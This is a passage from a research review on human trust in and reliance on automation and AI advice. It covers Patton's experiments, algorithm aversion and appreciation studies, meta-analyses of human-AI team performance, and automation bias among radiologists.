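Patton tested the model in three experiments in which people first worked with and without automation, then chose whether to use it. In the first, about 150 students ran a simulated warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of its filling up, while also matching package codes. The optional automation told them when to dispatch a truck and was right about 86% of the time. Patton made the code matching easy by using letters that looked different, or hard by using letters that looked alike.

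The harder version lowered performance on both tasks and raised participants' ratings of their workload. But it did not significantly change how many switched the automation on (60%, compared with 55% in the easy version), and it did not lower participants' confidence in dispatching trucks unaided. Participants who never used the automation had less trust in it and more self-confidence than the others. Those who used it at both opportunities trusted it no more than those who used it once, but had less self-confidence.

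Use also depended on the order of practice, at 65% among people who first did the task manually and 51% among those who started with the automation. Trust minus self-confidence was nearly identical in the two groups, so the model does not explain this difference. Patton suggests that the automation's benefits were more obvious to people who had already tried the task without it.

The second experiment changed the difficulty of the automated task itself. Fifty people recruited online steered a ship and had to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was following or hunting it. An aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised their accuracy from 26% to 43%. Use of the aid rose from 52% with five ships to 63% with twenty. The increase was significant when Patton compared only those two levels (p = 0.03), but not across all four (p = 0.13).

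People who did badly without the aid were no more likely to use it than people who did well (r = 0.01). Participants may have had trouble judging how much the aid helped, since the feedback did not show whether a mistake was theirs or the aid's.

In the third experiment, 86 people did the same task with 2, 15 or 28 other ships. Patton tried to change how difficult 15 ships seemed by first showing people either 2 or 28. This did not work, so the experiment could not separate perceived from actual difficulty, but it did show how trust, self-confidence and use changed with the number of ships.

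| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Self-confidence (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Use of the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

The results follow the pattern the model predicts. Between 2 and 15 ships, use rose by 33 percentage points while trust hardly changed and self-confidence fell by one point. Between 15 and 28 ships, neither self-confidence nor use changed much. (The dissertation's tables give self-confidence with 28 ships as 2.2, but its text gives 2.3, which fits the reported difference between trust and self-confidence.)

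The correlations support the model less clearly. In the third experiment, use correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with the difference between them. The difference accounts for about 10% of the variation in use, hardly more than the 8% for self-confidence alone. When Patton analysed several influences together, self-confidence and the number of ships predicted use, but trust did not. In the second experiment, trust had a stronger correlation with use (0.25) than self-confidence did (−0.08), and the correlation for the difference was 0.27, but none of these was significant. It is therefore uncertain whether the difference predicts use better than the stronger of the two ratings alone.

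Subtraction also adds noise, because the difference contains the errors of both ratings. If the ratings of trust and self-confidence each have a reliability of 0.80, have equal variance and correlate at 0.32, the reliability of their difference is (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.71. Patton tried to avoid the problem by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task. The combined answers correlated with use at 0.24 and predicted it less well than the subtraction did.

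A larger problem is that in all three experiments, Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after people had chosen. Patton did this in the first experiment to avoid making participants think about trust before they decided. But people who used the automation may have come to trust it through using it, and people who worked alone may have gained confidence from the practice. Thomas Sheridan, an early researcher in the field, suggested in 1989 that people want to trust the things they depend on. People's choices could therefore have affected their trust and self-confidence, as well as being affected by them.

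### How much poor measurement explains

Trust might guide reliance more strongly than these correlations suggest. Many experiments ask people to rate their trust only once, at the end, although trust rises and falls during use. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* warns that these ratings may reflect how the task went. In its first experiment, people who viewed a face-matching system favourably gained more accuracy from its help, but they gave their views only at the end, so they may have liked the system because it had helped them.

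Experiments also tend to give everyone the same machine, so trust varies little. Suppose trust and reliance correlate at 0.50 among all the users and machines in a hospital, but trust varies only half as much in an experiment with one machine. If trust relates to reliance in the same way in both settings, the correlation in the experiment will be about 0.28. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and the measure of behaviour, perhaps based on only a few choices, has a reliability of 0.50, the observed correlation will fall to about 0.18. A fairly strong relationship could therefore look almost as weak as the average in Patton's list.

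Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, used a design that avoids some of these problems. Each participant made 30 decisions with a simulated AI, answering once before and once after seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, their latest trust rating was strongly related to whether they switched. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of the AI's wrong answers when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct answers, compared with 40% otherwise.

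Each trust rating came before the decision it predicted, so the decision could not have influenced the rating. But Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign trust at random, so self-confidence might still explain part of the relationship. A doctor who has just got several cases wrong, for example, may both rate the AI more highly and defer to it more. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour but could not reliably identify when trust was high or low, so the result does not mean that behaviour is a good measure of trust.

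Trust questionnaires may also measure different things, or things other than trust. Patton used Lee and Moray's four questions, in which users rate a system's predictability and dependability, their faith in its future performance, and their overall trust in it. Someone may rate a system as predictable because it always makes the same mistake. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, trust ratings correlated strongly with usability ratings, so both sets of ratings may partly reflect a general liking for the system.

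Researchers also reword tested questionnaires. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines the use of one common trust scale, warns that altering its parts can easily undermine the evidence that it measures trust. Even unchanged questions can be interpreted differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same overall correlation of 0.425 that Warren and colleagues found between trust and agreement with an AI, but interprets the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". If some of the questions ask whether people intend to follow the AI, the correlation compares a stated intention with an act, and that link should be easier to find.

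Better measurement would probably raise the average correlation, but trust and reliance would still be different things. In the example of the four radiologists, the correlation is zero even though every rating is perfectly accurate. Correcting the correlation for measurement error also doesn't help a hospital that has only the imperfect questionnaire, because the uncorrected correlation still limits how well that questionnaire predicts its radiologists' behaviour.

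### Using trust scores to predict behaviour

Much of the evidence on what shapes trust comes from ratings alone, so its implications for behaviour depend on how closely reliance follows trust. Suppose a human-like voice raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations and affects reliance only through trust. If the correlation between trust and reliance is 0.15 and is entirely due to trust's effect on reliance, the voice will raise reliance by 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. With a correlation of 0.60, as in the collision-avoidance task, the increase would be 0.18 standard deviations. The voice might also change reliance directly, for example by making people feel less responsible for the task. In that case, the trust ratings would not indicate the size of the change or even its direction.

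Trust ratings are even less informative about whether people rely on a machine at the right times. Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers have to judge appropriate reliance case by case, from how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. All 22 experiments they reviewed measured this behaviour, and 20 also included subjective measures such as ratings. Experiments of that kind could report how closely the two kinds of measure agree, but Patton found when collecting studies that many papers report trust and reliance without the correlation between them. The correlation would be most useful if researchers reported it within each experimental group and measured trust and self-confidence before the person decides.

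Trust can matter even when it does not affect use. Patton points out that an operator who distrusts a system but has to depend on it may feel more stress and spend more time checking it, leaving less time for other work. The hospital could see from its software logs how often a radiologist accepted the alerts, but it would have to ask her whether she was comfortable doing so.

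## When people prefer human advice and when machine advice

A radiologist who doubts the lung-clot software can rely on her own reading or ask a colleague, so her choice depends on those alternatives as well as on the software. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's advice or decision to a machine's, and algorithm appreciation is the reverse. Of the two best-known sets of experiments, one found aversion and the other found appreciation. Differences in what they compared explain most of this apparent contradiction.

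### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants played a university admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done relative to their classmates, using details such as test scores and interview quality. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kinds of information.

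In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts, a human's forecasts, both or neither. Those who saw forecasts also saw the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether the model or the human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. In most of the studies, the human forecaster was the participant making the choice, but in the last one it was another participant.

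In every study, the model forecast better than the humans, whose average error was 15% to 29% larger in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen both sets of forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model do better overall.

The size of the effect varied across studies. Assuming roughly equal numbers chose the model and the human, the published test statistics imply that seeing both perform reduced the share choosing the model by about 40 percentage points in the first student study, about 24 points when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and only 13 and 16 points in the two airline studies. The aversion was weakest in the airline task, where the model had the largest advantage. In the first student study, about a third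 of those who saw both had seen the model do worse than they did. Excluding them lowers the reduction to about 33 points.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Part of that loss was a reasonable response to disappointment. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The true figures were 6 and 2, so the model fell short of expectations by 24 states and the people by 15. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected about half as many correct rankings, 16 and 9.

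Another measure from the same study does suggest a bias. People with no experience of either forecaster estimated the model's average error at 5.1 ranks, while people who had seen both estimated it at 6.5. The true figure was 4.4, so watching the model made estimates worse. Those who had seen both judged their own average error almost perfectly, at 8.3 ranks, and on average still thought the model was more accurate than they were. But across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

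### Advice labelled "algorithm"

Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) asked participants for an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise their answer. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In most of the experiments, the advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, so both descriptions were true. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice.

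| Task | Weight of advice from people | Weight of advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's body weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The same task, with advice from one other participant or an algorithm | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Forecasting the chart positions of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting whether someone would find a person attractive, funny and good company | 0.26 | 0.38 |

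In the first task, people gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The increase was about as large as the one in Bailey and colleagues' data when the adviser was described as good instead of poor.

Other researchers did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues described the attraction task to 119 academics, many of them specialists in judgment and decision-making, and offered a chance to win $100 for accurate predictions. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

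Participants also preferred the algorithm when they had to choose. In the body-weight task, 75% chose an algorithm's advice over another participant's. In the airline task, which Logg and colleagues borrowed from Dietvorst and colleagues, 88% chose to base their bonus on the model's forecast rather than another participant's, and 66% chose the model's forecast over their own.

People can show algorithm appreciation and still give an algorithm's advice too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. Ideally, participants would have moved their own estimates about halfway towards the single person's and almost all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% towards the algorithm's, so they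 fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm even though they used its advice more.

### What the experiments compared

The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the earlier studies, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or, in the airline task, had no clear preference. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are less willing to use an imperfect model after seeing it perform, which is different from a general dislike of algorithms. Logg and colleagues complain that later papers often cite the 2015 article as evidence of such a dislike.

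Whether people choose a machine's advice also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or another person's. People tend to favour their own judgment over anyone else's, so someone who rejects a machine's forecast and uses their own may be overconfident rather than averse to machines. This would explain why, in the airline task, fewer people chose the model over themselves (66%) than over a stranger (88%). In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, the national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person. A radiologist who overrules the software may likewise be no more open to a colleague's second opinion. To find out whether she dislikes machines in particular, a hospital would have to compare how she responds to the same reading from the software and from a colleague.

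Logg and colleagues' human advisers were ordinary participants, alone or in groups. People could prefer an algorithm to strangers' guesses and still prefer a doctor to an algorithm. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, included both peers and experts as human advisers. Students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, with the rest written by GPT-2, an early language model. They relied more on advice from ChatGPT, which used the newer model GPT-4, than on advice from their peers. They also relied more on linguistic experts than on peers. The task may have favoured ChatGPT, since people might expect one language model to be good at recognising another's writing.

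### Tasks that favour AI and tasks that favour people

People might also want a human for some tasks and a machine for others. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personalisation, meaning treatment suited to their individual circumstances. They tested this on 442 effects from 163 studies, including those by Dietvorst and colleagues and Logg and colleagues.

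The studies covered 93 decision contexts, such as cancer diagnosis. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable they thought AI was in each context and how much the task called for personalisation. People favoured AI for forecasting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis among the contexts where people resist AI.

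People preferred AI when both conditions held, with an average d of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans, with a d of −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If one person rated an AI, another rated a human in the same role, and ratings followed a bell curve, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time when both conditions held and 36% of the time otherwise.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* shows how the two conditions combine. The table below divides contexts at the median ratings, so "more capable" means more capable than in the typical context.

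| | Less need for personalisation | More need for personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) | −0.36 (−0.53 to −0.20) |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 (−0.99 to −0.41) | −0.40 (−0.59 to −0.22) |

When people see AI as capable, they mildly prefer it if they don't need personalisation and moderately prefer humans if they do. When they see AI as less capable, a need for personalisation does not add to their aversion. This fits the theory that either seeing AI as less capable or needing personalisation is enough to put people off it. The breakdown covers 414 of the 442 effects, and the results are similar without eight outliers or with only the better-designed half of the studies.

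The theory does not predict the results of individual studies very well. Even in the group most favourable to machines, the estimated true effects for 80% of studies range from −0.26 to 0.66, so people in some of these settings still prefer humans.

The capability ratings also came from coders, and the participants may have judged capability differently. A coder who dislikes the idea of a robot therapist may rate AI as bad at therapy for that reason, so the rating would partly reflect the preference it is meant to explain. But Qin and colleagues also tried replacing these ratings with others, such as how far a task involves logic or emotion, and none of these combinations predicted appreciation. This suggests that the pattern isn't just a preference for machines on logical tasks and people on emotional ones.

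Several other features changed the results. Appreciation was stronger:

- for robots than for algorithms without a body;
- for attitudes than for behaviour;
- in studies where each participant judged only an AI or only a human;
- in countries with low unemployment.

Aversion was stronger in countries where more people had a university education and used the internet. This resembles Tully and colleagues' finding that people in countries with more knowledge of AI tend to view it less favourably. Lu suggests that people who fear losing their job to AI are less likely to welcome it, which would explain the result for unemployment. But these comparisons cannot separate the effects of unemployment or education from those of the many other differences between countries.

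### How strong the average preference is

Two other meta-analyses found a small average preference for humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found an average d of −0.21. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects from 119,358 participants and found an average of −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08).

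Results vary widely around these averages. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, people prefer AI in about a third of the situations studied. As with the rankings of what shapes trust, the average depends on what researchers chose to study. It could have favoured AI if there had been more experiments on sales forecasts and fewer on medical care.

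Whether the human alternative was an expert helps to explain the conflict between the two original sets of experiments. Zehnle and colleagues found an average preference for humans when the alternative was an expert (−0.27) and almost no average preference when it was a non-expert (0.01). About four-fifths of the effects came from comparisons with experts, but Logg and colleagues' experiments used non-experts.

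In all three meta-analyses, people's response to AI depended on how capable it was. Li and colleagues found that describing an AI as more capable than humans raised acceptance by 0.48 standard deviations. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they performed equally well and −0.11 when the AI performed better, with negative values meaning a preference for the human. Only the first two averages were clearly different from zero. Since people preferred the human even when performance was equal, doubts about accuracy cannot explain all of the aversion to AI.

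People also seem to prefer AI that advises to AI that acts. In Li and colleagues' data, acceptance was 0.34 lower for an AI that carried out a task than for one that only gave advice. Zehnle and colleagues similarly found averages of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. Software that marks a scan for a radiologist should therefore meet less resistance than software that signs the report.

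Li and colleagues report that acceptance was lower when a task involved moral judgment (by 0.20) or sensitive personal information (by 0.23). Many medical decisions involve both and also need to be personalised, so it would be hard to tell which of the three makes patients prefer a doctor.

The evidence on robots and human-like AI is contradictory. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found much more aversion to robots (−0.83, from only 13 effects) than to other forms of AI. Li and colleagues found that human-like features reduced acceptance by 0.38, based on 18 effects, while Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less aversion to human-like AI, though the difference was not significant. With so few effects, the results could easily depend on which robots and chatbots each meta-analysis included.

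The agreement between these meta-analyses is also weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no experiments. They cover the same kind of study from much the same years, so many experiments probably appear in more than one of them.

### Judging advice and acting on it

In a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who had to accept or reject advice generally preferred it to come from a human, while people who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as those from humans when they did not have to follow them, but were more likely to adopt a plan from a human. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little to do with the person's own life.

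The other meta-analyses only partly support this. Qin and colleagues' finding that appreciation is stronger in attitudes than in behaviour is consistent with it. Li and colleagues found averages of −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, which do not differ significantly. But after they adjusted for other features of the AI, task, user and study, acceptance was significantly lower for behaviour, by 0.27. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was weaker in studies that measured behaviour (−0.14, compared with −0.23), but the difference was not significant.

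The disagreement may arise partly because "behaviour" covers different things. Li and colleagues include intentions to use an AI as well as actual use, so some of their behavioural results reflect only what people said they would do. Comparing bystanders with decision-makers is also not quite the same as comparing attitudes with behaviour, because a patient who says which treatment plan she would follow is making a decision of sorts but has not yet acted.

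Financial rewards appear to make people more willing to accept AI. In Li and colleagues' analysis, acceptance was 0.36 higher in studies that offered participants an extra reward, usually for accuracy. People may put aside a mild preference for human advice when following it could mean losing a reward. Logg and colleagues' participants, who could earn bonuses in most of the experiments, moved further towards the algorithm's advice than towards advice from people, so people do not always show an aversion to algorithms when they have to act.

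These results support, at most, a modest tendency for people to be less favourable to AI when they use it than when they judge it. A hospital that asks patients whether they approve of AI in general could therefore overestimate how many would accept an AI's recommendation for their own treatment.

### Evidence from weaker systems

Almost all of this evidence concerns systems much weaker than those of 2026. Dietvorst and colleagues' model was a statistical formula that used a handful of facts about each student or state. The algorithm in most of Logg and colleagues' experiments averaged people's guesses. The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' list date from 2022, so the experiments in them came before ChatGPT was in common use. Zehnle and colleagues' collection ends in 2023. Even Fu and Hanaki's experiment used advice from GPT-4, which dates from that year.

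Aversion seems to have shrunk as AI improved. The average in Zehnle and colleagues' data was −0.47 for studies published from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020. The few studies from before 2010 averaged −0.33, so the decline was not steady. Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year after adjusting for the features of the AI and the task that they had coded. This adjustment makes it less likely that acceptance rose only because researchers began studying tasks where people accept AI more readily, although Li and colleagues could not code every difference between old and new studies.

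The decline was uneven across kinds of response. In studies from 2020 onwards, people rated AI about as favourably as humans on qualities such as competence and usefulness (0.02), but they still felt less positive about AI (−0.17) and were less willing to use it (−0.19). If that pattern continues, better performance alone may not remove the remaining aversion.

Some of the old reasons for preferring humans may also have weakened. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments thought the model weighed information more consistently than they did, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This was a fair description of a fixed formula, but it is less clearly true of a chatbot that changes its answer when a user points out an error. Chatbots can also ask about a person's circumstances, so people may no longer see AI as impersonal in the way Qin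 and colleagues' theory assumes. We cannot tell from the older experiments whether people's views have changed.

Other findings depend less on the technology, so people will presumably continue to favour their own judgment, to think more highly of experts than of strangers, and to expect too much of a system before they have seen its mistakes. Irlenbusch's (2026) survey of experiments from 2020 to 2026, in *Human Trust in AI*, also concludes that people are neither simply averse to machine advice nor simply appreciative of it, because they underuse some good systems and rely too much on some bad ones.

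### Reducing aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to make people more willing to use algorithms. The average effect was 0.23, about the same size as the average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' data but less than half the size of the −0.50 that Qin and colleagues found for the less favourable contexts.

Capogrosso and colleagues divided the remedies into those that concern the person, the algorithm, and the context in which people use it. Changes to the context worked best (g = 0.55). They consider it most promising to tell users how many other people found the algorithm useful and to describe the task in more objective terms. A hospital could, for example, report how many of its radiologists found the clot software helpful.

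Neither approach improves the algorithm. If most radiologists liked the software because it was easy to use, a newcomer could learn little from their approval about whether to believe an alert. Increasing use helps only where people had been rejecting advice better than their alternative. Irlenbusch adds that some people refuse AI on principle, for example because they believe a person should make certain decisions about another person. Describing such a decision as objective would not answer their objection.

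The best-known way to reduce people's reluctance to use an algorithm is to let them adjust its output. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

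Limiting the adjustments also limits the damage that users can do. In the first of the 2015 studies, the model's paid forecasts were wrong by 22.1 percentiles on average and the participants' own by 26.6. If people could change each of the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles, and always changed it in the wrong direction, the average error would rise to at most 24.1, which is still lower than that of their own forecasts. With a limit of 5 percentiles, the maximum would be 27.1, slightly worse than their own forecasts. In practice some adjustments would help, so the actual error would be lower than these maximums.

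The same limit stops users from correcting large mistakes. Someone who knows that a student dropped out because of illness can still adjust the estimate by only 2 percentiles. The method also does not carry over directly to yes-or-no advice. When software flags a clot, a radiologist can only accept the alert or reject it.

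## Following wrong advice, rejecting right advice, and the effect on accuracy

A radiologist's accuracy with the clot software depends on which alerts she accepts. Accepting more of them improves her accuracy only if enough of the extra ones are right.

### Two rates that describe appropriate reliance

To see whether people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, researchers look at the cases where its advice contradicts a person's first answer. If a question has only two possible answers, either the person or the machine is right in each of these cases, and two rates describe what the person does:

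- how often they switch to the advice when it is right;
- how often they resist the advice when it is wrong.

Under-reliance lowers the first rate and over-reliance lowers the second. Some researchers call the two rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

Suppose a user judges 100 scans as "clot" or "no clot". Alone, the user is right on 70 scans and the AI on 80. Their errors are independent, so the AI is as likely to be wrong on the scans the user gets right as on those the user gets wrong.

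| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| User wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They disagree on 38 scans, and the AI is right on 24 of those. With the advice, the user's number of correct answers is

56 + 24 × (rate of switching to right advice) + 14 × (rate of resisting wrong advice).

A user who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows the AI in 75% of all disagreements, gets 56 + 18 + 3.5 = 77.5 scans right, which is better than working alone but worse than the AI. A user who follows the AI in 85% of the disagreements where it is right, and in 50% of those where it is wrong, gets 56 + 20.4 + 7 = 83.4 right. The second user follows the AI in 72% of disagreements overall, so a measure of how much people rely on the AI would hardly distinguish the two, even though the second user gets about six more scans right.

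To be more accurate than the AI in this example, the user has to reject wrong advice more than 1.7 times as often as right advice (24 / 14). The first user rejects both equally often, while the second rejects 50% of the wrong advice and 15% of the right advice. Even a user who settled every disagreement correctly would get only 94 scans right, because the user and the AI make the same mistake on the other six, with no sign of it on the screen.

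The same scans are often hard for people and software. If the user and the AI were both wrong on 15 scans instead of six, while each stayed as accurate as before, a user with perfect judgment would get 85 right. The second user, at the same rates as before, would get 80.25 right, hardly better than the AI alone. An AI that makes different mistakes from its user can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

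Judging reliance case by case also has the weakness of using information the user did not have. As with the snow forecasts, someone who cannot spot a system's errors may do best to follow it every time, yet each wrong answer they follow counts as over-reliance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar criticism by Hullman and colleagues, who argue that in some experiments not even an ideal decision-maker could have worked out the correct response, so the results are poor evidence that people are biased.

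A hospital cannot calculate either rate from a log of accepted and rejected alerts alone. It also needs to know what the radiologist thought before seeing each alert and whether the patient had a clot.

### Combinations compared with the better of the two

In the example, both users did better with the AI than without it, but only one did better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons, using 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. A positive g means the combination did better.

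| Comparison | Average effect, g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

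AI evidently helped people, but on average the organisations in these experiments would have got better results by using either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The loss of 0.23 is probably a little too large. Researchers identify the better performer from the same noisy results they use for the comparison, so chance tends to inflate its score. If 25 people and an AI were equally good, for example, the higher of their two measured scores would exceed their true level by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. This bias matters only where the two perform similarly, and it cannot explain a loss of 0.54.

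Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people using the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people using the AI 90%.

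People apparently could tell good advice from bad with the birds, but not necessarily with the reviews. If errors were independent and there were only two answers, people could have reached 69% accuracy on the reviews by following the AI in about 78% of disagreements, chosen at random. With the birds, following the AI at random could not have produced more than 81%. To reach 90%, people would have had to settle about 86% of disagreements correctly.

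The overall pattern could also arise without any difference in this ability. Suppose a user switches to right advice half the time and resists wrong advice 80% of the time. If the user alone is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the user with advice is right 79.2% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. If the two accuracies are swapped, the same rates give 82.2%, better than the user alone. People tend to favour their own judgment, and this habit reduces accuracy less when their judgment is better than the AI's.

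The average also depends on how many experiments used an AI that outperformed its users. By a rough calculation from the last two rows of the table, the average would have been about zero if people had outperformed the AI in 54% of the data. As AI improves, more workplaces will resemble the experiments in which adding a person's judgment lowered performance.

The finding about creative work is less secure because it comes from 34 effects and the average gain could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues think people may supply the ideas in creative work while the AI fills in routine text or detail. In nearly all the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made it again.

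According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again beat people alone (0.53, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

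AI agents did almost all the work for this second analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. An agent built on another company's model checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that different models can make the same mistakes, and their own manual checks were small.

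Only 54 of 451 experiments that compared people with and without generative AI also measured the AI on its own. The other 88% can show whether AI improves people's performance, but not whether people using AI do better than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who catches a few very serious errors may be worth keeping in the process, even if they introduce a larger number of minor ones and so lower average accuracy. For example, a radiologist who wrongly overrules the software on five healthy patients but catches one clot it missed is less accurate than the software alone, but may have saved a life.

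### Automation bias

Automation bias produces commission errors, when people follow wrong output, and omission errors, when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. Research on these errors began in aviation and later moved to medicine, where Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) carried out an early systematic review, *Automation bias*. They noted that decision support improved performance overall in most research, but that researchers often overlooked the new errors it introduced. Wrong advice raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with having no support. This is a relative increase, so if doctors without support would get 20 of 100 such cases wrong, doctors with wrong advice would get about 25 wrong. The estimate came from only four studies. Participants in three of them had a single task, which is evidence against the prevailing view that automation bias occurs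 only when people multitask.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues report much larger figures from a more recent experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades with a right suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
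|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are not directly comparable with the 26% because they measure the gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice, which combines the help from one with the harm from the other. For instance, if inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would have added about 20 points and wrong ones would have taken away about 40.

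If the rates in the table applied to the last 40 mammograms, where 70% of the suggestions were right, the inexperienced radiologists would have graded about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists would therefore have done better by accepting every suggestion, which would have given 70%. They were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions, but they were also the most likely to lose accuracy by rejecting suggestions, because they rejected so many right ones. Telling them to be more sceptical would reduce how often they followed wrong suggestions, but it would probably also lead them to reject more right ones.

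Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that automation bias depends on expertise, knowledge of AI and how hard the advice is to check, as well as on excessive trust. Explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. They consider getting users to check the advice themselves the most promising approach.

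Their review is more useful for learning when over-reliance occurs than how common it is. They included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, which left out experiments where people mainly erred by ignoring good advice. They also excluded conference proceedings, where much of the research on how people use AI is published.

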